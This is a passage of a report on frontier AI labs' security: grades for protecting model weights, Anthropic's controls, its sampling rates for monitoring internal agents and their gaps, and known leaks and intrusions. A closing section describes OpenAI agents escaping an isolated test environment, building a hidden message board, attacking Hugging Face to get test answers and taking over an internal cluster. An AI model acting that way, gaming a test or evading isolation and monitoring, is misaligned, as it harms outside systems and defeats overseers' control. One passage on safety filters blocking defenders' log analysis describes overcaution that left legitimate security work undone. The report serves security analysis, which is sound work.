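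Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, told the *Financial Times* that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what it takes to resist a state like China. She has studied both companies' security practices and spoke under her own name, so her judgement deserves more weight than that of the unnamed sources. But she may have relied on the same reviews, in which case her account and theirs are not separate evidence.

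According to Mehta, Rosen said the labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models. RAND's higher levels require similar measures, so a lab may be staying near SL3 partly to avoid slowing down. Rosen also thought the labs needed classified threat assessments and specialist expertise from the US government.

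Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. She thought they could do a lot more and that the government should make them. Her comment is about the labs' effort, so it is not evidence for or against a particular grade.

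The report came out in the same week as news that both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. A grade for weights doesn't cover research insights like this one. At about the same time, the two labs sped up an upgrade of their own encryption. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they now plan to move in 2027 to methods designed to withstand quantum computers, a change that had been several years away. The upgrade should make intercepted data harder to read, but it does little to stop an employee who has permission to open the files, or an intruder using that employee's account.

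### Other outside estimates

The grades in the *Financial Times* agree with at least one other estimate. An online essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. This is a single estimate for the whole group, so it can't show whether one company is well ahead of the rest.

Outsiders were worried about the labs' security before models became good at hacking. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and had concluded that some top labs had very poor protection against espionage. The insiders could describe internal practices that an external reviewer can't observe. But employees who talk to investigators may be unusually unhappy with their employer, and the labs have had more than two years to improve.

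A successful break-in is firmer evidence than an opinion, though it may concern a different part of the company. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that the Hacktron group that broke into OpenAI was three researchers from a small firm in India. An SL3 lab should be able to stop three people from taking its weights, but the researchers said they had reached internal code, so their success is compatible with an SL3 grade for weights.

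Hiring and spending show how hard a lab is trying, but not whether it has succeeded. Constantin reports that the head of the intelligence company Strider believes spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. If he is right, recruiting from the CIA, as OpenAI has done, is a sensible response. It may take years to improve security, and a new security chief can't quickly replace hardware or retrain thousands of colleagues.

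None of these sources grades Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI individually, so those labs may be better or worse protected than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's High security standard doesn't specify which attackers it is meant to stop, while Anthropic has named some attackers that it can't stop.

### Anthropic's account of its own protection

Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risks of its own work every few months. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the ASL-3 protections on its strongest models, which aim to keep weights safe from most attackers without a state behind them, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The company lists three groups that it doesn't claim to stop:

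- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new chains of attacks or by compromising an employee
- about ten other groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic wrote that defending against such insiders and the most skilled state attackers would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to rud.is, the company kept these limits in August and added that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers.

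Anthropic's statement about its own security is strong evidence, because the company knows its systems and has little to gain from making them sound weaker than they are. Its statement about other developers is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their networks and its own shortfall looks less serious if everyone shares it.

The February list also makes the *Financial Times* report more believable, at least for Anthropic. A lab that aims to stop criminals and corporate spies but not its own well-placed staff meets only part of SL3, which roughly fits the description "at or just below". The list doesn't depend on the reviews that Anthropic disputes.

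Whether the protections work against the attackers they do cover is a separate matter. The February edition lists ten controls. Four of them make a stolen password or login session less useful:

- Staff log in with physical security keys.
- Only devices that the company has approved can connect to systems containing weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved network locations.

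Three more make it harder to copy the weights. A second employee has to approve access, cloud settings prevent anyone from saving weights outside the company's own storage, and limits on outgoing traffic slow large transfers. Of the other three, one allows only approved software on employees' devices, one separates the more sensitive parts of the network from the rest, and one collects logs in one place so that software can flag unusual activity.

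Some of these measures belong to the upper half of RAND's scale. RAND first calls for approval by several people at SL3 and for limits on how fast data can leave at SL4, although it specifies hardware limits and Anthropic describes network limits. But a lab's grade depends on the easiest way to reach the weights, so no one can work it out from a list of controls. Anthropic also says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, but these have the same limits as any compliance standard when used to measure resistance to theft.

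Anthropic's security programme covers attacks on employees' devices, suppliers, buildings and cloud infrastructure, as well as attempts to gain extra privileges and to move data out. It has no separate category for recruiting, planting or pressuring people, which RAND includes among its nine families of attack. The omission is consistent with Anthropic's decision to leave sophisticated insiders out of scope.

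In April, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a few customers, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also reported errors in the company's security, training, monitoring and evaluation processes, which it had found while developing the model. Anthropic didn't consider the errors a significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but thought the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It had little time to improve, because by the summer it was using its unreleased Model 2 internally, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

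In August, Anthropic gave three reasons why its weights would become harder to protect, according to a summary on rud.is. First, new computing capacity gives attackers more places to attack, and the companies that provide it vary in how mature their security is. Second, models are improving faster than defences. Third, Anthropic is making it harder to get dangerous help from its models by legitimate means, for instance by checking customers more strictly, which makes theft more attractive by comparison. Better safeguards against misuse can therefore increase the need for security.

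AI also undermines one of the February exclusions. Anthropic could exclude about ten non-state groups because so few had the resources and skill to build new attacks from zero-days. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now find zero-days within hours, so a criminal gang with access to a similar model might launch attacks that once required one of those groups. The gang would not have a state's resources or backing, so under the standard's wording it would still be an attacker that Anthropic aims to stop. Anthropic would then have to defend against methods that it says it can't yet stop states from using.

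### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether the company meets its own ASL-3 standard, and much of the disagreement depends on the phrase "sophisticated insiders". In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic defines the phrase by access, including any insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Most readers would take it to mean employees with unusual skill, such as a security engineer who knows how to avoid detection.

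Under this definition, an engineer with no hacking experience is a sophisticated insider if she can apply for four hours of access to a server that runs Claude, and the standard doesn't cover the risk that she steals the weights. It does cover theft by an expert hacker in the marketing department who can't request that access, because he counts as an unsophisticated insider.

Critics argue that the exclusion is much broader than a reader of Anthropic's policy would expect. One critic estimates that hundreds of people have both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights, including some who work for other companies whose interests conflict with Anthropic's. According to the February report, Anthropic offers Claude Opus 4.6 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so employees of those companies may help to run systems that process its weights.

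Anthropic's security commitment covers corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders. A cloud company's employee who copied the weights for their employer would seem to be both, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has promised to prevent such a theft.

Critics also distinguish between kinds of permission. A technician may be allowed to restart a server that runs a model, but not to copy the weights to a new machine or work on them without detailed logging. A technician who does either has broken through a security barrier, despite having some legitimate access. On this view, a standard should cover anyone who exceeds their permissions and exclude only the few people who are allowed to move the weights freely.

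Anthropic's written definition doesn't draw this distinction. It excludes everyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, whatever they are allowed to do there, so the company can meet ASL-3 without being able to stop them. However, several of the ten controls, including approval by a second employee and limits on outgoing traffic, would hinder insiders as well as outsiders.

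The definition therefore helps Anthropic more on compliance than on safety. The company may well be following the text of its standard, but it describes ASL-3 as giving high protection against "most attackers". Most people who would like to steal a frontier model have no access to the servers that run it, so a standard can cover nearly all of them and still exclude some of those with the best chance of succeeding. However, some people must have access to the weights, and no lab can make all of them harmless.

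### How closely Anthropic monitors its agents

Anthropic has published more figures about how it monitors its own AI agents than about how it guards its model weights. The two overlap because agents work on the same network, often with an employee's permissions.

In February, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent made for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the remaining cases. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

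Each time the supervisor checked an action, it also reviewed all the agent's earlier actions in that session. If the supervisor had a 10% chance of checking each action, a harmful action followed by 20 others would have about an 89% chance of being reviewed, while one at the end of the session would have only a 10% chance. The system was therefore better at detecting long campaigns than single quick acts.

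The supervisor also had to recognise what it saw. It caught 91% of 187 artificial attack scenarios in one test, and 98% and 100% in two smaller tests with other material. Anthropic didn't run the same tests on the filter that removed false alarms. If the filter discarded some real cases, the whole system would have caught a smaller share than the supervisor did.

By August the company was checking some traffic more thoroughly and other traffic hardly at all. The table uses the rates that rud.is took from the August report.

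| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from common agent programs | All |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

According to rud.is, the summer's cyber incidents all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, if the monitor picks requests independently, it has only about an 18% chance of examining at least one of an agent's 100 requests. The company also acknowledged that the monitoring was simple to switch off and still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

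Someone from the outside evaluator METR was given inside access and spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. This is better evidence than a review from outside, because the tester could try attacks and see whether they worked. The test covered only the monitoring, though, so it can't confirm or refute an SL3 grade for the security of model weights.

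### Anthropic's plans for 2027

Anthropic publishes its security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. The goals also show what the company had not yet finished by then. By January 2027, for example, it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

The largest security goal is for Anthropic to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The improvements are meant to harden its internal systems against theft of model weights and tampering with training. In the same passage, Anthropic says that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", which fits poorly with a target of completing most of the list. If the list had 50 items and the company finished 40, it would probably meet its target, but an attacker could look for a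 way in through the remaining ten. Completing most of the list would still make attacks harder, because fewer routes would be open.

In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the security of machines it runs without a cloud company's software layer. Both matter more as it builds its own data centres. Using its own data centres could eventually reduce the number of outsiders with access to its weights, which would address part of the critics' complaint, but the company will also have to do more of the protection itself.

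Anthropic has also experimented with isolated networks, which RAND requires for stored weights at SL5. It planned to finish this phase by 15 May 2026, then moved the date to 30 September so it could put more people on general hardening. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and was running ordinary work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose under extreme security. It had paid less attention to the physical security a real isolated facility needs, and the prototypes don't yet protect its main models. Anthropic plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon, so its view may have become more optimistic since May.

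A second prototype checks that a model's answers come from the intended set of weights. To build it, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal model traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault. The check protects against someone secretly replacing or altering a model, but not against someone copying it.

In its Roadmap, Anthropic says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The statement is dated 22 February 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview, and the company left it in place in October. On its own, it is not an admission of weakness, since attackers adapt. Anthropic does commit to keeping its protections as rigorous as they were, but this is a promise about effort, which the company can keep even if attackers improve faster and its weights become easier to steal.

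### Why details stay secret and what it costs

Anthropic withholds parts of these documents to avoid telling attackers how its defences work, helping people misuse its models or revealing commercial secrets. In August it said it was also withholding details of certain weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. A model that had read about the gaps in its monitoring might be better at avoiding it.

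These are good reasons, but the redactions often hide what an outside judge needs. In the August list of ten security controls, Anthropic blacked out caveats to six and didn't reveal which six. One caveat might be that a single old storage system doesn't yet require a second employee's approval, which would hardly affect an SL3 grade. Another might exempt an entire training cluster, which could rule out SL3. Readers of the redacted list can't tell a minor caveat from a serious one.

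Keeping the full Roadmap secret probably hinders weaker attackers more than strong ones. Anthropic shares it with all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. An intelligence service could therefore get the whole document by recruiting one employee. Amateurs and most criminals could not get it, but Anthropic already expects to stop those attackers.

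A lab can let selected outsiders read the text it redacts from its public reports. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR saw all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. In April 2026 Anthropic promised the same for some external reviewers of its Mythos Preview assessment. It has since changed its policy on what it may redact, according to the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). Such arrangements make it harder for a company to hide embarrassing facts by claiming they must stay secret. But a reviewer can grade a lab's security only with the time, skill and permission to test its systems.

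Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August edition and thought it should next time. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually get, and plans to publish a policy proposal on the subject by 15 December. If those evaluators were allowed to examine weight security, they could publish a dated grade without describing any controls. Attackers would learn little from that, and Anthropic could no longer object that the assessors had not seen its systems.

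Until then, comparisons between labs can mislead, because a company that publishes its failures gives critics more to write about than one that keeps them to itself. According to thezvi, the August report disclosed several failures that Anthropic had no obligation to reveal. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to make all of them public.

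## Thefts, leaks and unauthorised access at AI labs

As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier lab's closed model weights is publicly known. However, people have obtained labs' internal messages, drafts and source code, and have used a restricted model without permission.

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model for years, whereas someone who gets unauthorised access to a running model can use it only until the lab notices and cuts them off. The lab can't take back leaked documents either, but they don't give anyone a working model.

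### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report carried by The Star and based on two unnamed sources.

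OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 and also informed the board. The public learned of it more than a year later from the New York Times. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), the executives didn't disclose it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Fortune (2024) reported that they also didn't think the hacker was tied to a foreign government.

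That reasoning suits a company whose main secret is its customer list better than it suits an AI lab, whose most valuable ideas can fit in a forum post and could be useful to a rival for years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the hacker found any such ideas.

### Anthropic's drafts and code, March 2026

On 26 March 2026 the magazine *Fortune* told Anthropic that outsiders could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files connected with its website. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) traces the leak to Anthropic's web publishing system, which made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Staff had apparently forgotten to mark some files.

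Many of the files were discarded banners and logos. Others described Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet announced, and the cybersecurity risks it posed, as well as a private retreat for the heads of large European companies. Anthropic blamed human error and said that the leak did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. It closed off the files after *Fortune* contacted it.

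Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 31 March 2026). Claude Code connects users to Anthropic's models but does not contain their weights.

Anthropic published the material in both leaks by accident, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well it resists an attack. They are better evidence of its security maturity, because two such mistakes within a week suggest that the company had no dependable check on what its staff made public. It was then about to release its most capable hacking model to selected customers.

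### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few organisations, but Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that a group of outsiders had used the model continuously since its release and still had access. One member was an Anthropic contractor. The group also drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI labs with training data.

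Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that the outsiders exploited vendors' shared accounts and API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model on the company's servers. The group reportedly wanted to try out new models rather than attack anyone. It may also have reached other Anthropic models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident went beyond the vendor's system, according to the *Financial Review*, as cited in Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*.

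Anthropic's August Risk Report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described an incident on the platforms where contractors rate and label its models' answers. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a handful of people working for data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to obtain an API key and try models that their jobs didn't involve. Access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

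The press reports and Anthropic's account probably describe the same event. Both describe access to Mythos Preview in April involving contractors, API keys and a vendor's systems. The two-week period also fits, because a group that started at the model's release would have had about that long before the story broke. The group's claim that it still had access is consistent with this if the tip came from the journalists or from someone who spoke to them.

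Some details of the two accounts match less well. The group Bloomberg described included one contractor and relied partly on the Mercor data, while Anthropic describes several contractors and a flaw in a platform. Hackread mentions vendors that do penetration testing, a form of red-teaming, whereas Anthropic mentions data-labelling vendors. Anthropic has not publicly linked the two accounts. If they describe separate events, the record is worse, because two groups would have gained access to the same restricted model in the same month.

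Anthropic's response was fast, but its detection was poor. The 90-minute response began when somebody outside the company told it what was happening, and by then the route had been open for weeks. If the contractors had said nothing, they might have kept their access much longer.

An attacker could also have reached these platforms without exploiting any flaw. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by the vendors rather than Anthropic, had access to them between May 2025 and April 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors during that time. A foreign agency could have used such a job to run Anthropic's models with the biological filters off, although it would have had no way to copy the weights.

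### Suppliers and business software

The theft from Mercor, a supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic, also affected its customers. The hackers auctioned private data, including training material and identity records that someone could use to impersonate the experts Mercor had hired. A lab can't repair a supplier's network, and it may not learn for some time what a thief found there.

Labs also depend on office software made by other companies. In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems through such software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the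 agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, notes that some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights.

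The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral acted properly. Cathedral described it as a wake-up call for American companies, saying that weaknesses in everyday business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken some of the bounty's rules and not fully disclosed what it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had minimised its access to data. Both companies have a financial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

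Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought that managing connected outside software is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have done it better. His opinion is the most useful one on the case because he was neither the attacker nor the target, although he based it on only one side's report.

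Two details count in Anthropic's favour. Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring also flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, a clear improvement on April, when the company needed a tip, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. But both details come from Anthropic, and it isn't clear how much of the activity its monitoring missed.

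Cathedral's result resembles Hacktron's, the small group that accessed OpenAI's internal code with Claude's help and then reported the flaws. In both cases, a few people with AI tools reached sensitive material at a frontier lab, but neither group came close to showing that it could copy a model.

### Insiders and physical access

Employees can take secrets without hacking anything. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over roughly a year, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly involved with technology companies in China. The files described how to build the machines that train models, but did not include a model's weights.

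Spies can also plant listening devices in a lab's offices. Tangermann mentions that a Saudi man was under arrest in October 2026, accused of bugging a conference room used by OpenAI's executives. The accusation is unproven, but a hidden microphone would help a thief who wants research insights, because it picks up plans and explanations that nobody has written down. Anthropic's 2024 list of intended security measures included regular sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices.

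### The nearest cases to a theft of weights

Weights have leaked from AI companies, but only after the companies had given them to outsiders. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

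Neither leak required anyone to break into a lab's storage. Both became known because the leaker put the files where anyone could download them, but an intelligence service or competitor that stole a model would keep it secret.

Stealing a model's weights requires access that unauthorised use of the model doesn't provide, however long that use lasts. The contractors who used Mythos Preview could send it questions and read its answers, but they couldn't open the servers that held its weights. To copy the weights, they would have had to get past Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, which are among the more than 100 controls it uses to protect the weights.

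### How capable the known intruders were

The table places each case on RAND's scale of attackers, which runs from amateurs at OC1 to the top operations of the most capable states at OC5. These placements are rough estimates because nobody has published what the intruders spent.

| Case | Who or what it took | Approximate class | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | One hacker, apparently without a state's help | OC2 or lower | Two unnamed people told a newspaper |
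| Anthropic's drafts, March 2026 | Basic technical knowledge and no break-in | OC1 | Journalists told Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A few people, with a contractor's access | OC1 or OC2 in skill, OC3 in access | An outside tip |
| OpenAI's code, 2026 | Three researchers using Claude | About OC2 | The researchers told OpenAI |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | A start-up's AI agents, over several days | About OC2 | Anthropic's monitoring and Cathedral's own report |
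| Google's data-centre files | One employee | OC3, as an insider | A criminal case |

Cathedral is the hardest to classify. Tangermann quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who described its staff as "a bunch of kids who have just started a company". But the start-up had raised $160 million and held contracts with at least three federal agencies, so it could afford far more than an OC2 budget. Its class depends on what this one operation needed, which seems to have been a small team, some computing power and a few days.

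If an attacker with few resources breaks into a lab's systems, that is strong evidence that those systems are weak. If three people can read a lab's code, a state agency with a hundred almost certainly can too. But the break-in does not show that systems the attacker left alone are also weak. Messages and sales records, for which a lab may accept weaker protection, are on different parts of the network from the model weights.

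The absence of weight theft in these incidents does not show that the defences around the weights held, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone involved tried to copy a model. Cathedral and Hacktron were looking for flaws to report, the people using Mythos Preview wanted to try the model, and the readers of Anthropic's drafts were journalists. Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software were the closest thing to a test of those defences, and they lasted only days.

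### What the absence of known thefts shows

The public learns of a theft only if somebody notices it and the news gets out. If a lab has a 40% chance of noticing when a state steals its weights, and the public has a 25% chance of hearing about a theft the lab has noticed, the public would hear of one such theft in ten. Someone who initially thought it 30% likely that a state had stolen a particular model, and then heard nothing, should still think it about 28% likely.

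Criminals who steal weights to demand a ransom are much easier to notice than thieves who keep quiet. If the public would hear of 80% of ransom thefts, the lack of any reports should lower a 30% suspicion that one has happened to about 8%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no one has stolen weights and publicised it, but very weak evidence about the attackers that labs find hardest to stop.

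Known cases give some idea of how well labs detect security and safety failures. Anthropic learned about its exposed drafts from journalists and about the misuse of Mythos Preview from a tip. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic about incidents its models had caused, including one that had gone undetected for about three months. When Anthropic found that a setting had disabled both the biological filters and the records of what they would have flagged, it concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely to exist.

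Those failures mostly concern systems that don't hold model weights, and Anthropic keeps a closer watch on the systems that do. The absence of reported thefts is therefore somewhat more reassuring about weights than about research insights, which an employee can memorise and take with them without leaving any record. But a state that had compromised the monitoring could steal weights without leaving a trace.

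Some observers suspect that thefts or misuse have already gone undetected. David Lindner, a corporate security chief, told Fortune in April that if a group of enthusiasts could get access to Mythos Preview, hostile states and criminals probably had it too. He offered no evidence beyond the ease of the first intrusion. His argument is reasonable for access through a vendor, where a hostile user could have looked like any other contractor, but it isn't evidence that any outsider has the model's weights.

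Labs also decide what to disclose. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public. Anthropic published its account of the API key four months after the event, and thezvi noted that much of what it disclosed there was voluntary. Casar complained in the letter that the company had not fully answered questions about which incidents it had disclosed to governments, affected parties or the public. With so few cases, one company's choice to publish or stay silent can greatly change the record, which can't be used to compare how often different labs lose secrets.

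If labs had to report thefts, a lack of reports would be better evidence that they had not detected any, though some thefts could still go unnoticed. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended counting the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", even if it had not yet caused harm. The theft clause covers only weights, so it would not have applied to the hacker who read OpenAI's forum or the contractors who used Mythos Preview.

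## Cases in which labs' own models left their test environments

In 2026, while labs were measuring their models' hacking skill, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached real computer systems they weren't meant to access. These models tested defences much more severely than the known human intruders had.

How a model got out of its test environment matters more for judging a lab's security than how much damage it did. A model needs skill to break through working controls, but hardly any to use a connection that somebody left open by mistake. A model that testers deliberately gave internet access hasn't broken out, though it may still attack systems outside the test.

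### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder took many thousands of separate actions over a weekend, stealing credentials, moving through several internal clusters and accessing a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The company did not know whose model had carried out the attack.

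Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. Both had reduced refusals and were working on ExploitGym, the test of exploiting known flaws. They broke out of their environment, which had no direct internet access, and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, the trouble had begun two months earlier. The weak point was an internal service from which agents could install software packages. It had its own internet connection, and agents found ways to use the service for other purposes.

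| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents in the package service. More agents added notes, which grew into an unauthorised message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time. |
| 26 June | Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. |
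| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests, and within about a day agents were back on the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
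| 19 July | Agents took control of a research cluster at OpenAI, and a security alert prompted an investigation. |

The agents started with 14 Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the public internet, and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the platform's software. OpenAI found that they ran commands on 41 production workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

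For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that agents had worked out a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

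The agents gained nothing from the effort. Some had read online that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version didn't make that check. Many agents were also stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join in. Some agents read the board, recognised that the others were attacking a real company and declined to take part.

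### Damage inside OpenAI

OpenAI admitted that its models had also "compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure". On 19 July, agents gained full administrator control of a cluster that supported the virtual machines in which agents work. They obtained access tokens for the system that stores OpenAI's cloud secrets and changed network settings, which might have exposed a few internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked.

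The cluster takeover involved another model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training. The model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package service. The takeover did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents got out of an isolated environment, gained higher privileges and moved to other machines, as a human intruder would have to do early in a theft of model weights. They also had the advantage of running on OpenAI's own computing power. Taking over this cluster is not the same as reaching the weights, which a lab should keep behind further barriers.

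Several of the flaws the models exploited were zero-days in the package service, so OpenAI could not have closed them by installing updates. In that respect, the models' skill exceeded the defences. Other weaknesses were more ordinary. Many research jobs shared one credential for the service, and on 19 July agents exploited an operating system flaw that was already public. A single service also stood between supposedly isolated agents and the internet. OpenAI concluded that a company should always use several independent controls rather than rely on one.

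### The warnings OpenAI missed

By late June, OpenAI had enough information to stop the agents. Staff who responded to an alert on 27 June correctly linked it to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board, but let the test continue. The leaders who handled the crash a week later did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. After they closed the routes they had found, the next set of agents found others.

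This was a failure of security maturity as well as resistance. OpenAI's tools detected the agents, but nobody connected one team's observations with another's. The alert that led to a full investigation came 22 days after the June alert.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner than OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring picked it up within days, and the company had already begun to contain the damage when OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI had first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then.

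Safeguards on other labs' models slowed the defenders. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the work in hours, when it would normally take days.

The independent review covers little of OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June or the cluster takeover on 19 July. For those events, the public depends on OpenAI's own account, which the security company CrowdStrike helped check as a paid adviser. The account is still fairly credible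 because much of it embarrasses OpenAI.

### Anthropic's open test environments

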